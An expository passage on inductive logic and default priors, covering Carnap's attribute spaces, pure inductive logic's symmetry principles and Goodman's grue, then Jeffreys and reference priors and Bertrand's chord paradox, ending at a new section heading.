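It does not help when someone divides an existing family more finely. Suppose one speaker sorts things into "red" and "not red", while another uses six colour words, one of which is "red". Let λ be 2 for both speakers, and suppose all ten things observed so far are red. For the first speaker, the probability that the next one is red is 11/12, or 0.92. For the second, red's share of the imaginary observations is 2/6, so the probability is 0.86.

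### Attribute spaces

Carnap's last work, "A Basic System of Inductive Logic", was published after his death in two parts, in 1971 and 1980. In it he added geometry to the language through attribute spaces. An attribute space has distances between qualities, and a predicate such as "red" corresponds to a region of it, as in Gärdenfors's later conceptual spaces. *Analogical reasoning* (Douven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the addition of geometry as the point at which Carnap gave up trying to define induction by the form of sentences alone.

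The space provides two new quantities. The first, γ (gamma), is the width of a region as a fraction of the whole space, and it replaces the equal share 1/k. If red takes up a fifth of the colour space and λ is 2, then after ten red things the probability of another is (10 + 2/5)/12, or 0.87. The number of other colour words makes no difference. If a speaker divides red into crimson and scarlet, the prediction for red stays the same, because the widths of the two parts add up to the width of red.

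The second quantity, η (eta), measures how similar two attributes are. Under the earlier formula, observing an orange thing lowers the probability of red exactly as much as observing a blue thing does. With η, orange things can support the expectation of red ones more than blue things can.

Carnap left this system unfinished, and Douven and colleagues call its attribute spaces underdeveloped. They continue the project with the conceptual spaces that Gärdenfors and others have since developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap thought that whether to take "green" or "grue" as a basic predicate was a practical question about which framework to adopt, so he did not mean the geometry to settle it by logic.

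The value of λ is still open too, and so is the way to measure the colour space, which has to be settled before we can say that red takes up a fifth of it. The same difficulty arose with the unseen book cover, because a range of colours takes up a different share of the spectrum in wavelength than in frequency. Someone who prefers one of these scales for γ needs a reason from physics or the psychology of colour.

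## Symmetry and language invariance in pure inductive logic

Carnap's last system can't be used until someone has measured the space of colours. Jeff Paris, Alena Vencovská and other mathematicians at the University of Manchester instead give the predicates no meaning. Following Carnap, they call the subject pure inductive logic. In *Six Problems in Pure Inductive Logic*, Paris and Vencovská (2018) describe its language as a "blank sheet". An agent who has no idea what the predicates stand for must still give every sentence a probability, and the question is which ways of doing so are rational.

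Pure inductive logicians propose principles that a rational agent might accept and prove what follows from them, without first defining rationality. Hill and Paris (2013), in *The Counterpart Principle of Analogical Support by Structural Similarity*, compare this to studying a differential equation that came from a model of a bridge. If the solutions don't fit the bridge, the model is at fault, not the equation.

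### Five principles

Most of the principles are symmetries, which require a sentence's probability to stay the same when the sentence is changed in certain ways. The examples in the table use the predicates "red" and "heavy", which give four atoms.

| Principle | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exchangeability | Swapping the names of individuals changes no probability | "a is red and b is not" is as probable as "b is red and a is not" |
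| Predicate exchangeability | Swapping two predicates throughout changes no probability | "a is red but not heavy" is as probable as "a is heavy but not red" |
| Strong negation | Swapping a predicate with its negation throughout changes no probability | "a and b are both red" is as probable as "neither a nor b is red" |
| Atom exchangeability | Reshuffling the atoms in any way changes no probability | If a is red and heavy, b is as likely to be red and light as to be neither red nor heavy |
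| Johnson's sufficientness postulate | The probability that the next individual falls in an atom depends only on how many individuals the agent has observed and how many of them fell in it | If three of ten things were red and heavy, the other seven don't affect the probability that the eleventh is |

Constant exchangeability is the condition that Carnap and Neth both use. Huttegger (2016) notes that Carnap, especially in his early work, thought of such symmetries as requirements of rationality. This one already says something about learning. Bruno de Finetti proved that, with an unlimited supply of individuals, an exchangeable function behaves as if someone had picked the proportions of the atoms at random and then drawn each individual independently in those proportions. Let x be the unknown proportion of one atom. The probability that the first individual falls in it is the average of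 x, and the probability that the first two both do is the average of x². The probability for the second, given the first, is therefore

average(x²) / average(x) ≥ average(x),

because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. So observing an instance never makes another instance less probable. It may leave the probability unchanged, as it does under Carnap's m-dagger.

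Strong negation looks wrong for a word like "red", since most things are some other colour. Hill (2013) replies in *Reasoning by Analogy in Inductive Logic* that this is information about colours, and the agent should explicitly condition on it. Before she knows anything about "red", its probability is 1/2. Once she learns that red is one of six colours and that everything has exactly one of them, it falls to 1/6. The same reply works for the die and its two outcomes, "six" and "not six".

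Atom exchangeability is much stronger than the three principles above it in the table. Hill proves that swapping predicates with each other or with their negations produces exactly the reshufflings of atoms that preserve the number of predicates on which any two atoms differ. With three predicates there are 48 of these, while atom exchangeability requires invariance under all 40,320 reshufflings of the eight atoms. For predicates that apply to one individual at a time, Paris and Vencovská showed in *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example* that atom exchangeability amounts to giving every sentence the same probability as its translations. Atom exchangeability is thus a limited form of representation independence, covering redefinitions that turn atoms into atoms.

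### Which functions survive

The logician W. E. Johnson proposed the sufficientness postulate before Carnap began this work. Together with constant exchangeability, it determines Carnap's λ-continuum, up to the choice of λ. This result requires a language with at least two unary predicates. With only one predicate there are two atoms, so for a given sample size the number of individuals in one atom determines the number in the other. The postulate then adds nothing to exchangeability, and many functions outside the continuum satisfy it.

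Johnson's postulate isn't obviously right. A person might expect the world to contain fewer kinds of thing if the other seven things in the example were all alike than if they were varied. Under the postulate, this difference can't affect her prediction.

Nix and Paris began from a different principle. Learning that one individual is red and heavy should not make it less probable that another is red, whatever else the agent knows, and the same should hold whenever one description entails another. This sounds at least as reasonable as Johnson's postulate, but combined with atom exchangeability it leads to another one-parameter family of functions, which shares only its extreme members with Carnap's. Paris and Vencovská had hoped that if all the plausible principles were consistent, this would support the idea of a single rational answer, but the principles are inconsistent even for these simple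 languages.

Paris and Vencovská imagine an agent who knows which worlds are possible but not which one he lives in. He gives two sentences the same probability whenever some rearrangement of the worlds that preserves the overall structure turns one sentence into the other. For one-place predicates, only one probability function respects all these symmetries, the member of Carnap's continuum with λ = 0. It puts all individuals in the same atom and gives each atom an equal chance of being that one. An agent who used it would become certain, after seeing one red, heavy thing, that everything is red and heavy.

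### Adding predicates

Atom exchangeability deals with redefinitions in a vocabulary of fixed size. Adding vocabulary requires a separate condition, unary language invariance, where "unary" predicates are those that apply to one individual at a time. A probability function satisfies this condition if it belongs to a family with one function for each finite unary language, all satisfying constant and predicate exchangeability. Whenever one language contains another, the functions for the two languages must give the same probability to each sentence of the smaller one.

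Hill and Paris defend the condition by arguing that nobody should assume at the start that her language is all the language there could ever be. Kließ and Paris explain that the condition has to include predicate exchangeability, because otherwise an agent could extend her function by making an arbitrary choice for each new predicate, and the condition would exclude almost nothing of interest.

Carnap's functions satisfy the condition if λ stays fixed as the language grows. Even m-star for two predicates satisfies it, because it belongs to the family in which λ is always 4, but using m-star in every language violates it.

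Some functions cannot be extended at all. Hill and Paris describe one on which individuals vary in exactly one of two respects. Either some are red and some are not, while all or none are heavy, or some are heavy and some are not, while all or none are red. This function satisfies constant and predicate exchangeability, but there is no symmetrical way to add a third predicate, "smooth". By symmetry, exactly one predicate in every pair would have to vary. If "red" varied, then "heavy" and "smooth" could not, so that pair would contain no varying predicate.

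Kließ and Paris prove a representation theorem that describes every probability function satisfying unary language invariance. The theorem can be explained with an infinite table that has a row for each predicate, a column for each individual, and a yes or no in every cell. The table gives a probability function for a language with two predicates if two rows are picked at random to serve as the predicates and columns are picked at random to serve as the individuals. The language-invariant functions are exactly the weighted averages of functions made from tables in this way. Picking a third row has no effect on the two already picked, so adding a predicate to the language doesn't change the probabilities already assigned.

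A second theorem covers every function that satisfies predicate exchangeability, including those that cannot be extended. Each equals (1 + c)w₁ − c·w₂ for some c ≥ 0, where w₁ and w₂ are language invariant.

In *Representation Theorems for Strong Predicate Exchangeability in Pure Inductive Logic*, Kließ (2018) proves the same pair of results for a principle that lies between predicate and atom exchangeability and allows reshuffling only among atoms with the same number of negated predicates. Kließ admits there may be no compelling reason to adopt this principle for its own sake, although it follows from a weakened version of Johnson's postulate.

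The theorems leave the choice of table and weights open, so they don't supply a prior. They also cover only unary languages. Kließ and Paris expect their result for language invariance to extend to relations, and Kließ expects something similar for the intermediate principle, but neither paper proves it.

If every function in the family also satisfies atom exchangeability, the construction becomes simpler. Each individual may belong to a hidden kind or to none. Each kind gets an atom at random, with all atoms equally likely, and so does each individual without a kind. Adding a predicate gives each kind one more random property. Every function that satisfies both language invariance and atom exchangeability is a weighted average of functions built this way.

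### Relations

Many facts concern relations between individuals, such as who likes whom. A state description then specifies, for every ordered pair of people, whether the first likes the second, and people no longer fall into atoms that can be reshuffled. The Manchester group looks instead at which people are indistinguishable. Two people are indistinguishable in a state description if one could consistently add to it that they are the same person.

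The spectrum of a state description lists the sizes of its groups of indistinguishable individuals. Suppose Ann and Bob like everyone, including themselves, and Carl likes nobody. Ann and Bob are indistinguishable from each other but not from Carl, so the spectrum is {2, 1}. The spectrum is also {2, 1} if Ann and Bob like only Carl, and Carl likes nobody. Spectrum exchangeability requires state descriptions with the same spectrum to have the same probability, so these two must be equally probable. For unary predicates, given constant exchangeability, spectrum exchangeability is equivalent to atom exchangeability.

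Landes, Paris and Vencovská (2008), in *Language Invariance and Spectrum Exchangeability in Inductive Logic*, studied the two conditions together. Functions on unary languages that satisfy both language invariance and atom exchangeability can be extended to languages with relations, where they satisfy spectrum exchangeability. The extension still uses hidden kinds. For a relation such as "likes", a coin toss for each ordered pair of kinds decides whether members of the first like members of the second.

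Spectrum exchangeability and language invariance together guarantee a modest form of induction, in which a new individual is at least as likely to be indistinguishable from the members of a larger group as from those of a smaller one. Paris and Vencovská list as an open problem whether spectrum exchangeability alone guarantees this.

### Swapping the unexamined emeralds

These symmetries have a consequence for Goodman's emerald example. Suppose every emerald is green or blue, and take "green" and "examined before t" as the two predicates. All the emeralds observed so far are green and were examined before t, so all the evidence lies in one atom.

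We can now swap two of the other atoms, "green and unexamined" and "blue and unexamined", where "unexamined" means not examined before t. Neither appears in the evidence, so the swap leaves the evidence unchanged. But it turns the statement that the next emerald is green and unexamined into the statement that it is blue and unexamined. By atom exchangeability, the two statements have the same probability given the evidence. If the next emerald is known to be unexamined, the probability that it is green is therefore 1/2.

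Carnap's formula gave the same answer, but the argument applies to every function that satisfies atom exchangeability and gives unexamined emeralds a positive probability, however many green emeralds people have observed. In terms of hidden kinds, an unexamined emerald cannot belong to any kind observed so far, and a new kind is equally likely to have either colour.

Replacing "green" with "grue" swaps the atoms in the same way, since the two words differ only for unexamined emeralds. A method that satisfies atom exchangeability is therefore unaffected by Goodman's redefinition, but only because it projects neither predicate to unexamined emeralds.

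With λ = 2 and ten green emeralds examined before t, such a method gives a probability of 11/12 that the next emerald is green, if nothing else is known about it. It gives the same probability that the emerald is grue. Both probabilities are high because the next emerald will probably be another green one examined before t, so the figure for green does not show that the method projects "green".

An agent can satisfy the three weaker symmetries without giving the answer 1/2, by applying Carnap's formula separately to each predicate and multiplying the results. The next table gives the probability that an unexamined emerald is green, given that ten emeralds examined before t were green, with λ = 2 throughout.

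| How the agent applies the formula | With "green" as a basic predicate | With "grue" as a basic predicate |
|---|---|---|
| To the four atoms | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| To each predicate separately | 11/12 | 1/12 |

The second method lets an agent learn about unexamined emeralds, but what she learns depends on the vocabulary, because the method treats whichever colour word is basic as independent of examination. Neth would say that the choice between "green" and "grue" expresses a belief about emeralds. An agent with no background knowledge has no such belief, because she doesn't know that either predicate is about colour.

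### Attempts to restore analogy

The second method works by analogy. An unexamined green emerald shares one predicate with the observed ones and an unexamined blue emerald shares none, so the evidence favours green. Carnap introduced η to allow for such reasoning, but atom exchangeability rules it out by treating every pair of different atoms alike.

Counting shared predicates also depends on the vocabulary. If "grue" replaces "green", the unexamined blue emerald, rather than the green one, shares a predicate with the observed stones. In 1974, David Miller used an example about the weather to make this kind of objection to the idea that a theory is closer to the truth if it gets more of the basic predicates right.

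Hill surveys several proposals for restoring analogy. Brian Skyrms considered a wheel of fortune that can stop at north, east, south or west. He averaged four of Carnap's functions, each biased towards one direction and, to a lesser extent, its neighbours. The resulting probabilities are no longer unchanged under every permutation of the four outcomes. After one north, the probability of another is 0.40, compared with 0.22 each for east and west and 0.16 for south, as one would hope. But Roberto Festa found that the pattern soon breaks down. After five souths and five wests, a further south raises the probability of north more than a further east does, although east is next to north and south is opposite.

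Theo Kuipers and Ilkka Niiniluoto added a separate parameter for similarity, but this violates constant exchangeability, so the names of the individuals can affect the probabilities. Hill regards this as a fatal flaw.

Jan-Willem Romeijn kept constant exchangeability but gave up predicate exchangeability. In his example, the agent first predicts whether a person is male and then whether the person is married, with different settings for men and women. Observing a bachelor can then be more relevant to predictions about husbands than observing a wife, but the method treats the two predicates differently.

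Patrick Maher started from the method of treating predicates separately, which has the drawback of ignoring which properties go together. Suppose an agent has seen ten black swans and ten white cats. Half of the animals were black and half were swans, so with λ = 2 the probability that the next is a black swan is 1/4. It would also be 1/4 if she had seen ten black cats and ten white swans. Applying the formula to the atoms instead gives 0.48 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Maher, like Carnap, therefore took a weighted average of the two methods. Hill points out that the average doesn't always respect analogy. Maher also gave up strong negation, arguing that an unobserved individual is more likely not to be a raven than to be one.

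Paris and Vencovská report that keeping the three weaker symmetries is largely incompatible with respecting analogy. Suppose that atoms which differ on fewer predicates must support each other more strongly, whatever the background evidence. With one predicate, almost any function that satisfies the three symmetries meets this requirement. With two, only a handful do, and they have no other obvious attractions. With three or more, none do. If the requirement applies only when the background evidence is a complete state description, whether the two are compatible is still open, but nobody knows of an example with three or more predicates.

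The result depends on comparing atoms by the number of predicates they share. The requirement is much easier to meet if atom A counts as more similar than atom B to a third atom only when A shares with it every predicate that B does and at least one more. The method that treats predicates separately then satisfies the requirement for any number of predicates, but it still can't capture whether blackness is associated with swans or with cats.

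Hill and Paris turned to another kind of analogy, based on the structure of sentences. If we replace all the predicates and names in a sentence with new ones, learning that the new sentence is true should not make the original less probable. For example, learning that the first three pears in an orchard are all green shouldn't lower the probability that the next three all contain maggots, since the green pears suggest that the fruit is fairly uniform.

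This principle follows from unary language invariance. With infinitely many predicates and names available, a sentence has infinitely many renamed copies, and the symmetries make these copies exchangeable. An agent can therefore treat the copies as individuals and truth as a predicate of them. De Finetti's theorem then gives the result, as it did for ordinary individuals.

Even under language invariance, combining analogies does not always increase support. *Combining Analogical Support in Pure Inductive Logic* (Paris and Vencovská 2016) gives the example of a father wondering whether his son will enjoy *The Sound of Music*. The boy enjoyed *Toy Story*, and an aunt enjoyed *The Sound of Music*. Each fact alone supports the prediction that he will enjoy it, but under some language-invariant functions, both facts together support it less than one does alone.

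Unlike analogy between atoms, structural analogy is compatible with atom exchangeability. But any function that satisfies atom exchangeability still gives an unexamined emerald an even chance of being green, so structural analogy can't help to choose between green and grue.

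## Priors designed to survive a change of parameter

Pure inductive logic deals with predicates, but scientists often want to estimate a number, such as a mass or a failure rate, and they can write the same number on many scales. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres, an example that *Typical Worlds* (2019) retells. What is the probability that a cube has a side of no more than 1 metre? Indifference over side lengths gives 1/2. The area of a face can be anything up to 4 square metres, so indifference over areas gives 1/4. The volume can be anything up to 8 cubic metres, so indifference over volumes gives 1/8. (*Typical Worlds* has 1/4 for volume, but that is the figure for area.)

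The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published a similar problem in 1889: what is the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle? The chord is longer whenever its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. Drory's *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) sets out Bertrand's three answers.

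| What is chosen uniformly | Choices that give a long chord | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The chord's direction from one end | 60 degrees out of 180 | 1/3 |
| The chord's distance from the centre | The inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, anywhere in the circle | An inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

The trouble arises even with finitely many chords. About 1/3 of all the chords joining 1,000 evenly spaced points on the circle are long, compared with about 1/2 of 1,000 evenly spaced parallel chords. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) also replaces the continuum with finite sets of actual chords, to try to preserve the puzzle.

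### Jeffreys's rule

In 1946 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published a rule for choosing priors that gives the same answer on every scale. For a continuous quantity, a prior is a density, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval. If someone replaces a parameter θ with another parameter φ, such as φ = θ², some intervals stretch and others shrink. To keep their probabilities the same, the density has to change by a compensating factor:

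density for φ = density for θ × |dθ/dφ|.

Indifference breaks this equation because it makes both densities constant, although dθ/dφ usually varies.

Jeffreys found a quantity that changes by exactly the right factor. Let p(x | θ) be the probability of data x if the parameter has the value θ. The Fisher information is the average, over the data that might occur, of the squared slope of log p(x | θ):

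I(θ) = E[(d log p(x | θ)/dθ)²].

It is large where a small change in θ would make a big difference to the probabilities of the data. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to φ is the slope with respect to θ times dθ/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives I(φ) = I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², and therefore

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|.

Jeffreys made the prior proportional to √I, where I is the Fisher information. Applying his rule directly to φ gives the same prior as applying it to θ and then converting the result to φ. This prior is uniform on the scale where the Fisher information is constant, which means that the data make neighbouring values equally easy to distinguish everywhere on that scale.

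Suppose a treatment has an unknown probability p of success. In one trial, the slope of the log probability is 1/p after a success and −1/(1 − p) after a failure. The average of the squares is

p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(p(1 − p)).

Running ten trials multiplies the Fisher information by ten, which doesn't change the shape of the Jeffreys prior. The prior is still proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is highest near p = 0 and p = 1.

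Suppose 7 of 10 patients recover. The next table gives the mean of p after the update, which is also the probability that the next patient recovers.

| Scale on which the prior is uniform | Density for p, up to a constant | After 7 of 10 | After 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p itself | 1 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| The angle whose sine is √p (Jeffreys) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 0.700 | 0.700 |

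These are also the predictions of Carnap's formula for one predicate, (7 + λ/2)/(10 + λ), with λ equal to 2, 1 and 0. Carnap could not find a convincing reason to prefer one value of λ. Jeffreys's rule gives λ = 1, but it derives this value from the probabilities of the data, which Carnap did not consider when he chose λ.

The prior that is uniform in log-odds usually carries the name of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, describe a derivation by Novick and Hall, who wanted a prior so weak that it would yield a usable distribution only after at least one success and one failure. Haldane's prior is improper, which means that the total area under the curve is infinite. If three out of three patients recover, the area is still infinite after the update, and the probability of another recovery is undefined. (Carnap's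 formula with λ = 0 gives 1, the result he disliked.)

### The plan of the experiment

Jeffreys's rule gives no answer for the cube factory until someone specifies how the cubes will be measured, because Fisher information is defined only relative to possible data. Suppose an inspector will measure a side with a ruler whose typical error is the same for every cube. The information is then constant in side length, so the prior is uniform in side length and the probability of a side of no more than 1 metre is 1/2. If the inspector will instead weigh the cube, on scales whose typical error is the same for every weight, the prior is uniform in volume and the probability is 1/8. The answer under Jeffreys's rule doesn't depend on the choice of parameter, but it does depend on the measuring instrument, even before the inspector has learned anything about the cube.

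The usual example concerns when to stop collecting data. A doctor could plan to treat exactly ten patients, to stop at the seventh recovery, or to stop at the third failure. All three plans could end with seven recoveries and three failures. If each patient recovers with probability p, the second plan takes 7/p patients on average, so its Fisher information is 7/p times that of a single trial, and the extra factor of 1/p changes the shape of the prior.

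| Plan | Jeffreys prior, up to a constant | Mean of p after 7 recoveries and 3 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Treat ten patients | p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2) | 0.682 |
| Stop at the seventh recovery | p^(−1) (1 − p)^(−1/2) | 0.667 |
| Stop at the third failure | p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1) | 0.714 |

Under every plan, the likelihood of this record is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. Jeffreys's rule violates the likelihood principle, which many statisticians accept and which requires the same conclusions from experiments whose likelihoods are proportional.

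Kass and Wasserman point out that the order of experiments can matter too. Suppose the doctor treats ten patients, of whom seven recover, and then continues until one more recovers, which takes two patients. If she takes her prior from the first experiment and updates on both, the mean of p is 0.654. If she runs the experiments in the opposite order, with the same results, the mean is 0.640.

The statistician José Bernardo defends this kind of dependence in *Non-informative priors do not exist*, a published dialogue (Irony and Singpurwalla 1997). He uses such a prior to ask what one could conclude if one's earlier knowledge had as little influence as possible compared with the data. A different experiment would provide different data, so the prior with the least influence may also differ. This reply is coherent, but it means that the prior no longer expresses an opinion about the treatment,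 since a doctor's plan for when to stop the trial gives her no reason to change her mind about whether the drug works.

### Several unknown quantities

With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of its determinant. The rule is still invariant under changes of parameter, but it can give bad answers.

Suppose a laboratory weighs n objects twice each and wants to know the variance of the weighing error, σ². The objects' weights are also unknown, so there are n + 1 unknowns. Let s² be the sum of the squared deviations of all the readings, each measured from the average for its own object. As n grows, s²/n approaches the true variance, but the determinant rule gives the estimate s²/(2n − 2), which approaches half the true variance.

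Jeffreys had already noticed a related problem in the simpler case of a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. His general rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ², but he preferred 1/σ, which he got by treating the mean separately. In the weighing problem, 1/σ gives the estimate s²/(n − 2), which approaches the correct value. However, this repair requires someone to decide which parameters to treat separately.

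A prior that works well for each quantity can work badly for a combination of them. Suppose someone measures 100 quantities once each, with errors of standard deviation 1, and wants to estimate the sum of their squares. If all the true values are 0, the squares of the measurements add up to about 100. A uniform prior on each quantity leads to an estimate of about 200, although the true sum is 0. The prior looks uninformative about each quantity separately, but Bernardo points out that it implies strong knowledge about the sum of their squares.

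### Reference priors

Bernardo proposed in 1979 that the prior should depend on the question. He and James Berger developed the proposal into the method of reference priors. This method uses the prior under which the data are expected to provide the most information about the quantity of interest.

For one parameter, the expected information from an experiment is the average of

log(density of θ after the data / density of θ before the data),

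taken over the values of θ and the data that the prior makes probable. A change of parameter multiplies both densities by the same factor, |dθ/dφ|, which cancels. Whichever prior maximises this quantity on one scale therefore maximises it on every other.

If the experiment is repeated a fixed number of times, the best prior typically puts all its probability on a few isolated values, so the statistician imagines the number of repetitions growing without limit. In the limit, under mild conditions, the best prior is the Jeffreys prior for a single continuous parameter and the uniform prior for a finite set of possibilities. *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) notes that a family of other measures of information also leads to the Jeffreys prior.

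With several parameters, the statistician first picks the one of interest. She finds a reference prior for the others with that one held fixed, averages them out, and then applies the one-parameter method to the resulting model. If the parameter of interest is the mean μ of a normal distribution, the result is Jeffreys's preferred prior, 1/σ. If it is the ratio φ = μ/σ, the prior for φ and σ is proportional to 1/(σ√(2 + φ²)). The first prior would be constant if rewritten in terms of φ and σ, so the two priors are different.

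Bernardo thinks we cannot avoid using different priors for different questions. With the prior 1/σ, the conclusions about μ/σ depend on the data only through the statistic t, and the distribution of t depends only on μ/σ. So a colleague told only t should be able to reach the same conclusions from some prior for μ/σ. In 1972 Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid proved that no such prior exists. Statisticians call this a marginalization paradox, and it can arise only with improper priors.

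Bernardo's method also removes one kind of dependence on refinement. Suppose all ten things observed so far are red. If there are m colour words, the determinant rule gives the next thing a probability of (10 + 1/2)/(10 + m/2) of being red, which is 0.95 with two colours ("red" and "not red") but 0.81 with six. If the frequency of red is the parameter of interest, the reference prior gives 10.5/11, or 0.95, for any number of colours. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* distinguishes invariance under one-to-one changes of parameter from invariance under regrouping, and Jeffreys's rule was designed only for the first.

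But if someone asks about each of six colours in turn, the reference prior for each question gives a probability of 10.5/11 for red and 0.5/11 for each of the others. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the six add up to 13/11, so nobody could consistently hold them all at once.

The order of the remaining parameters can matter too. Bernardo reports that in most problems it doesn't affect the conclusions about the parameter of interest. *Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks* (2018) finds that choosing an order is a serious practical difficulty, but shows that the difficulty disappears for some models with a diagonal information matrix. *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution* (2025) reports that both orderings of its two parameters give the same prior. This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because for any two-parameter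 model the paper's formula reduces to Jeffreys's determinant rule, which doesn't depend on the order.

Many users would prefer a single prior for all the questions they might ask. After years of looking for one, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) wrote in *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* that "we were not going to find the general solution". They recommend using the common reference prior if all the natural parameters share one. Otherwise, they would look for a hierarchical model, in which the parameters are drawn from a distribution, or take a geometric average of the separate priors. The first and last options bring back the problem of choosing a description, since someone has to decide which parameters are natural or which ones to include in the average.

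### Symmetry and thrown straws

E. T. Jaynes started from symmetry instead of information. Suppose one statistician records temperatures and another adds a constant to every reading. If neither knows anything about the true temperature, they face the same problem and should use the same prior. That prior must give an interval the same weight after any shift, so it must be uniform. If the second statistician instead multiplies every reading by a constant, the same reasoning gives an unknown standard deviation σ a prior proportional to 1/σ, which is uniform in log σ.

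Shifts and rescalings each form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. A Haar measure assigns sizes to regions so that no transformation in the group changes a region's size. For shifts it is ordinary length, and for rescalings it is length on a logarithmic scale.

When shifts and rescalings occur together, their order matters, and there are two Haar measures. The left measure gives the prior 1/σ² and the right measure gives 1/σ. The argument about two statisticians leads to 1/σ², as does Jeffreys's determinant rule. Statisticians usually prefer 1/σ, partly because its 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

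The right Haar prior can still depend on how people record the data. Peter McCullagh's example uses the Cauchy distribution, which has a centre μ and a width σ. If measurements have a Cauchy distribution, so do their reciprocals. Someone who records the measurements gets the prior 1/σ, but someone who records the reciprocals and converts the resulting prior back to μ and σ gets 1/(σ(μ² + σ²)). So an engineer who records electrical resistance could reach different conclusions from one who records its reciprocal, conductance.

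In 1973 Jaynes used symmetry to argue that Bertrand's problem has one correct answer. The problem doesn't mention the orientation, size or position of the circle, so he required the distribution of chords to be unaffected by changes in any of them. Drory goes through the derivation, which describes each chord by its midpoint:

1. Rotating the circle makes no difference, so the density of midpoints depends only on their distance r from the centre.
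2. Changing the size of the circle makes no difference, so the probability that the midpoint is within r of the centre is (r/R)^q, where R is the radius of the circle and q is some positive number. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q.
3. Moving the circle makes no difference. Jaynes imagined long straws thrown at the floor without regard to where the circle is. The same straw cuts different chords from the circle in its old and new positions, and the two sets of chords have the same distribution only if q = 1. The answer is 1/2.

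Jaynes also threw straws at a circle on the floor, and the results fitted his distribution.

Drory objects to the third step. Suppose someone throws darts instead and draws the chord whose midpoint is where the dart lands. If the circle moves, the dart still lands in the same place, but the chord changes. Invariance now requires midpoints to be spread evenly over the circle's area, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

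The answer 1/3 seemed to fail at the second step, but Drory recovers it by describing chords with two angles. An experimenter at the centre spins a pointer, walks to the edge in the direction it points, and spins again to choose the direction of the chord. The size and position of the circle have no effect on the angles. The problem doesn't specify which way the experimenter faces before each spin, so both angles must be uniformly distributed, which makes the probability 1/3. All three procedures are invariant under rotation, scaling and movement of the circle, but they differ in what happens to a chord when the circle moves. Jaynes had already used straws to decide what the symmetry meant, so the straw experiment can't show that 1/2 is the only correct answer.

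Another approach is to average over all the ways in which someone might throw the straw. Nicholas Shackel argues against this in *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference* (2024). According to *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026), one of his objections is that such an average needs a probability distribution over probability distributions, so the paradox arises again for that distribution. Sassoli de Bianchi answers that many such distributions give the same average. If one divides the range of possible distances into equal lengths and requires that shuffling them makes no difference, the average must be uniform in distance, whatever else one assumes.

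But this reply assumes a notion of equal length, and Sassoli de Bianchi proves that it must. Suppose distances run from 0 to 2. Indifference to shuffling requires a uniform distribution, which gives the interval from 0 to 1 a probability of 1/2. If we squeeze that interval into the interval from 0 to 1/2 and stretch the rest to fill the gap, the squeezed interval keeps its probability of 1/2, but a uniform distribution gives it only 1/4. No distribution is indifferent to both shuffling and stretching, so indifference alone cannot determine how to measure the size of an interval.

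On his view, the measure has to come from a physical description of what is thrown. For a straight stick, the measure stays the same when the plane is shifted or rotated, and the probability is 1/2. Two pebbles dropped independently on the circumference give 1/3, and one pebble dropped inside the circle gives 1/4. He regards it as largely a matter of taste whether this solves the paradox or shows that the question was incomplete. The question seems incomplete, since Bertrand asked about a chord without specifying the physical process that produces it.

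### Defaults and their dangers

Many of these priors are improper, including the uniform prior over all real numbers. Bernardo advises against interpreting such a prior as a probability distribution, and recommends judging it only by whether it leads to sensible conclusions given the data.

An improper prior can give misleading probabilities. In *The formal definition of reference priors*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) discuss a case in which someone has a hidden positive whole number and reports, with equal probability, half of it (rounded down), twice it, or twice it plus one. If the report is 10, the hidden number is 5, 20 or 21. A uniform prior over the positive whole numbers, which is improper, makes these equally probable, so "20 or 21" gets 2/3. But a person who always bets on the two larger candidates wins only when the report is the half, which happens one time in three whatever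 the hidden number. Weighting each number n by 1/n corrects this. Berger and colleagues therefore accept an improper prior only if proper priors confined to larger and larger ranges approximate its conclusions well on average over the data.

Improper priors can also leave an infinite total after the update. This happens with a common prior for the variation between groups, such as hospitals, because it gives infinite weight to variation near zero, which the data cannot rule out. Bernardo recounts that some researchers overlooked the problem and obtained attractive computer plots of distributions that did not exist. Replacing the prior with a very spread-out proper one makes the total finite, but Kass and Wasserman warn that the conclusions may then depend heavily on how spread out it is.

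Jeffreys came to think of priors as conventions. In 1931 he wrote that a given set of data supports only one probability for a proposition, and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. By 1955 he allowed that there might be many equally good methods, and suggested that scientists could choose among them by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement.

Kass and Wasserman reported in 1996 that few statisticians still claimed that any prior represents pure ignorance, and that most judged default priors mainly by how well they performed in repeated use. But two laboratories that use different default priors may disagree, whereas results in different units can be converted exactly. The disagreement is usually small when there is plenty of data, as it was after 70 recoveries in 100. Kass and Wasserman consider it dangerous to trust any default prior when there are few observations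 for each unknown quantity.

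## Maximum entropy when outcomes are subdivided

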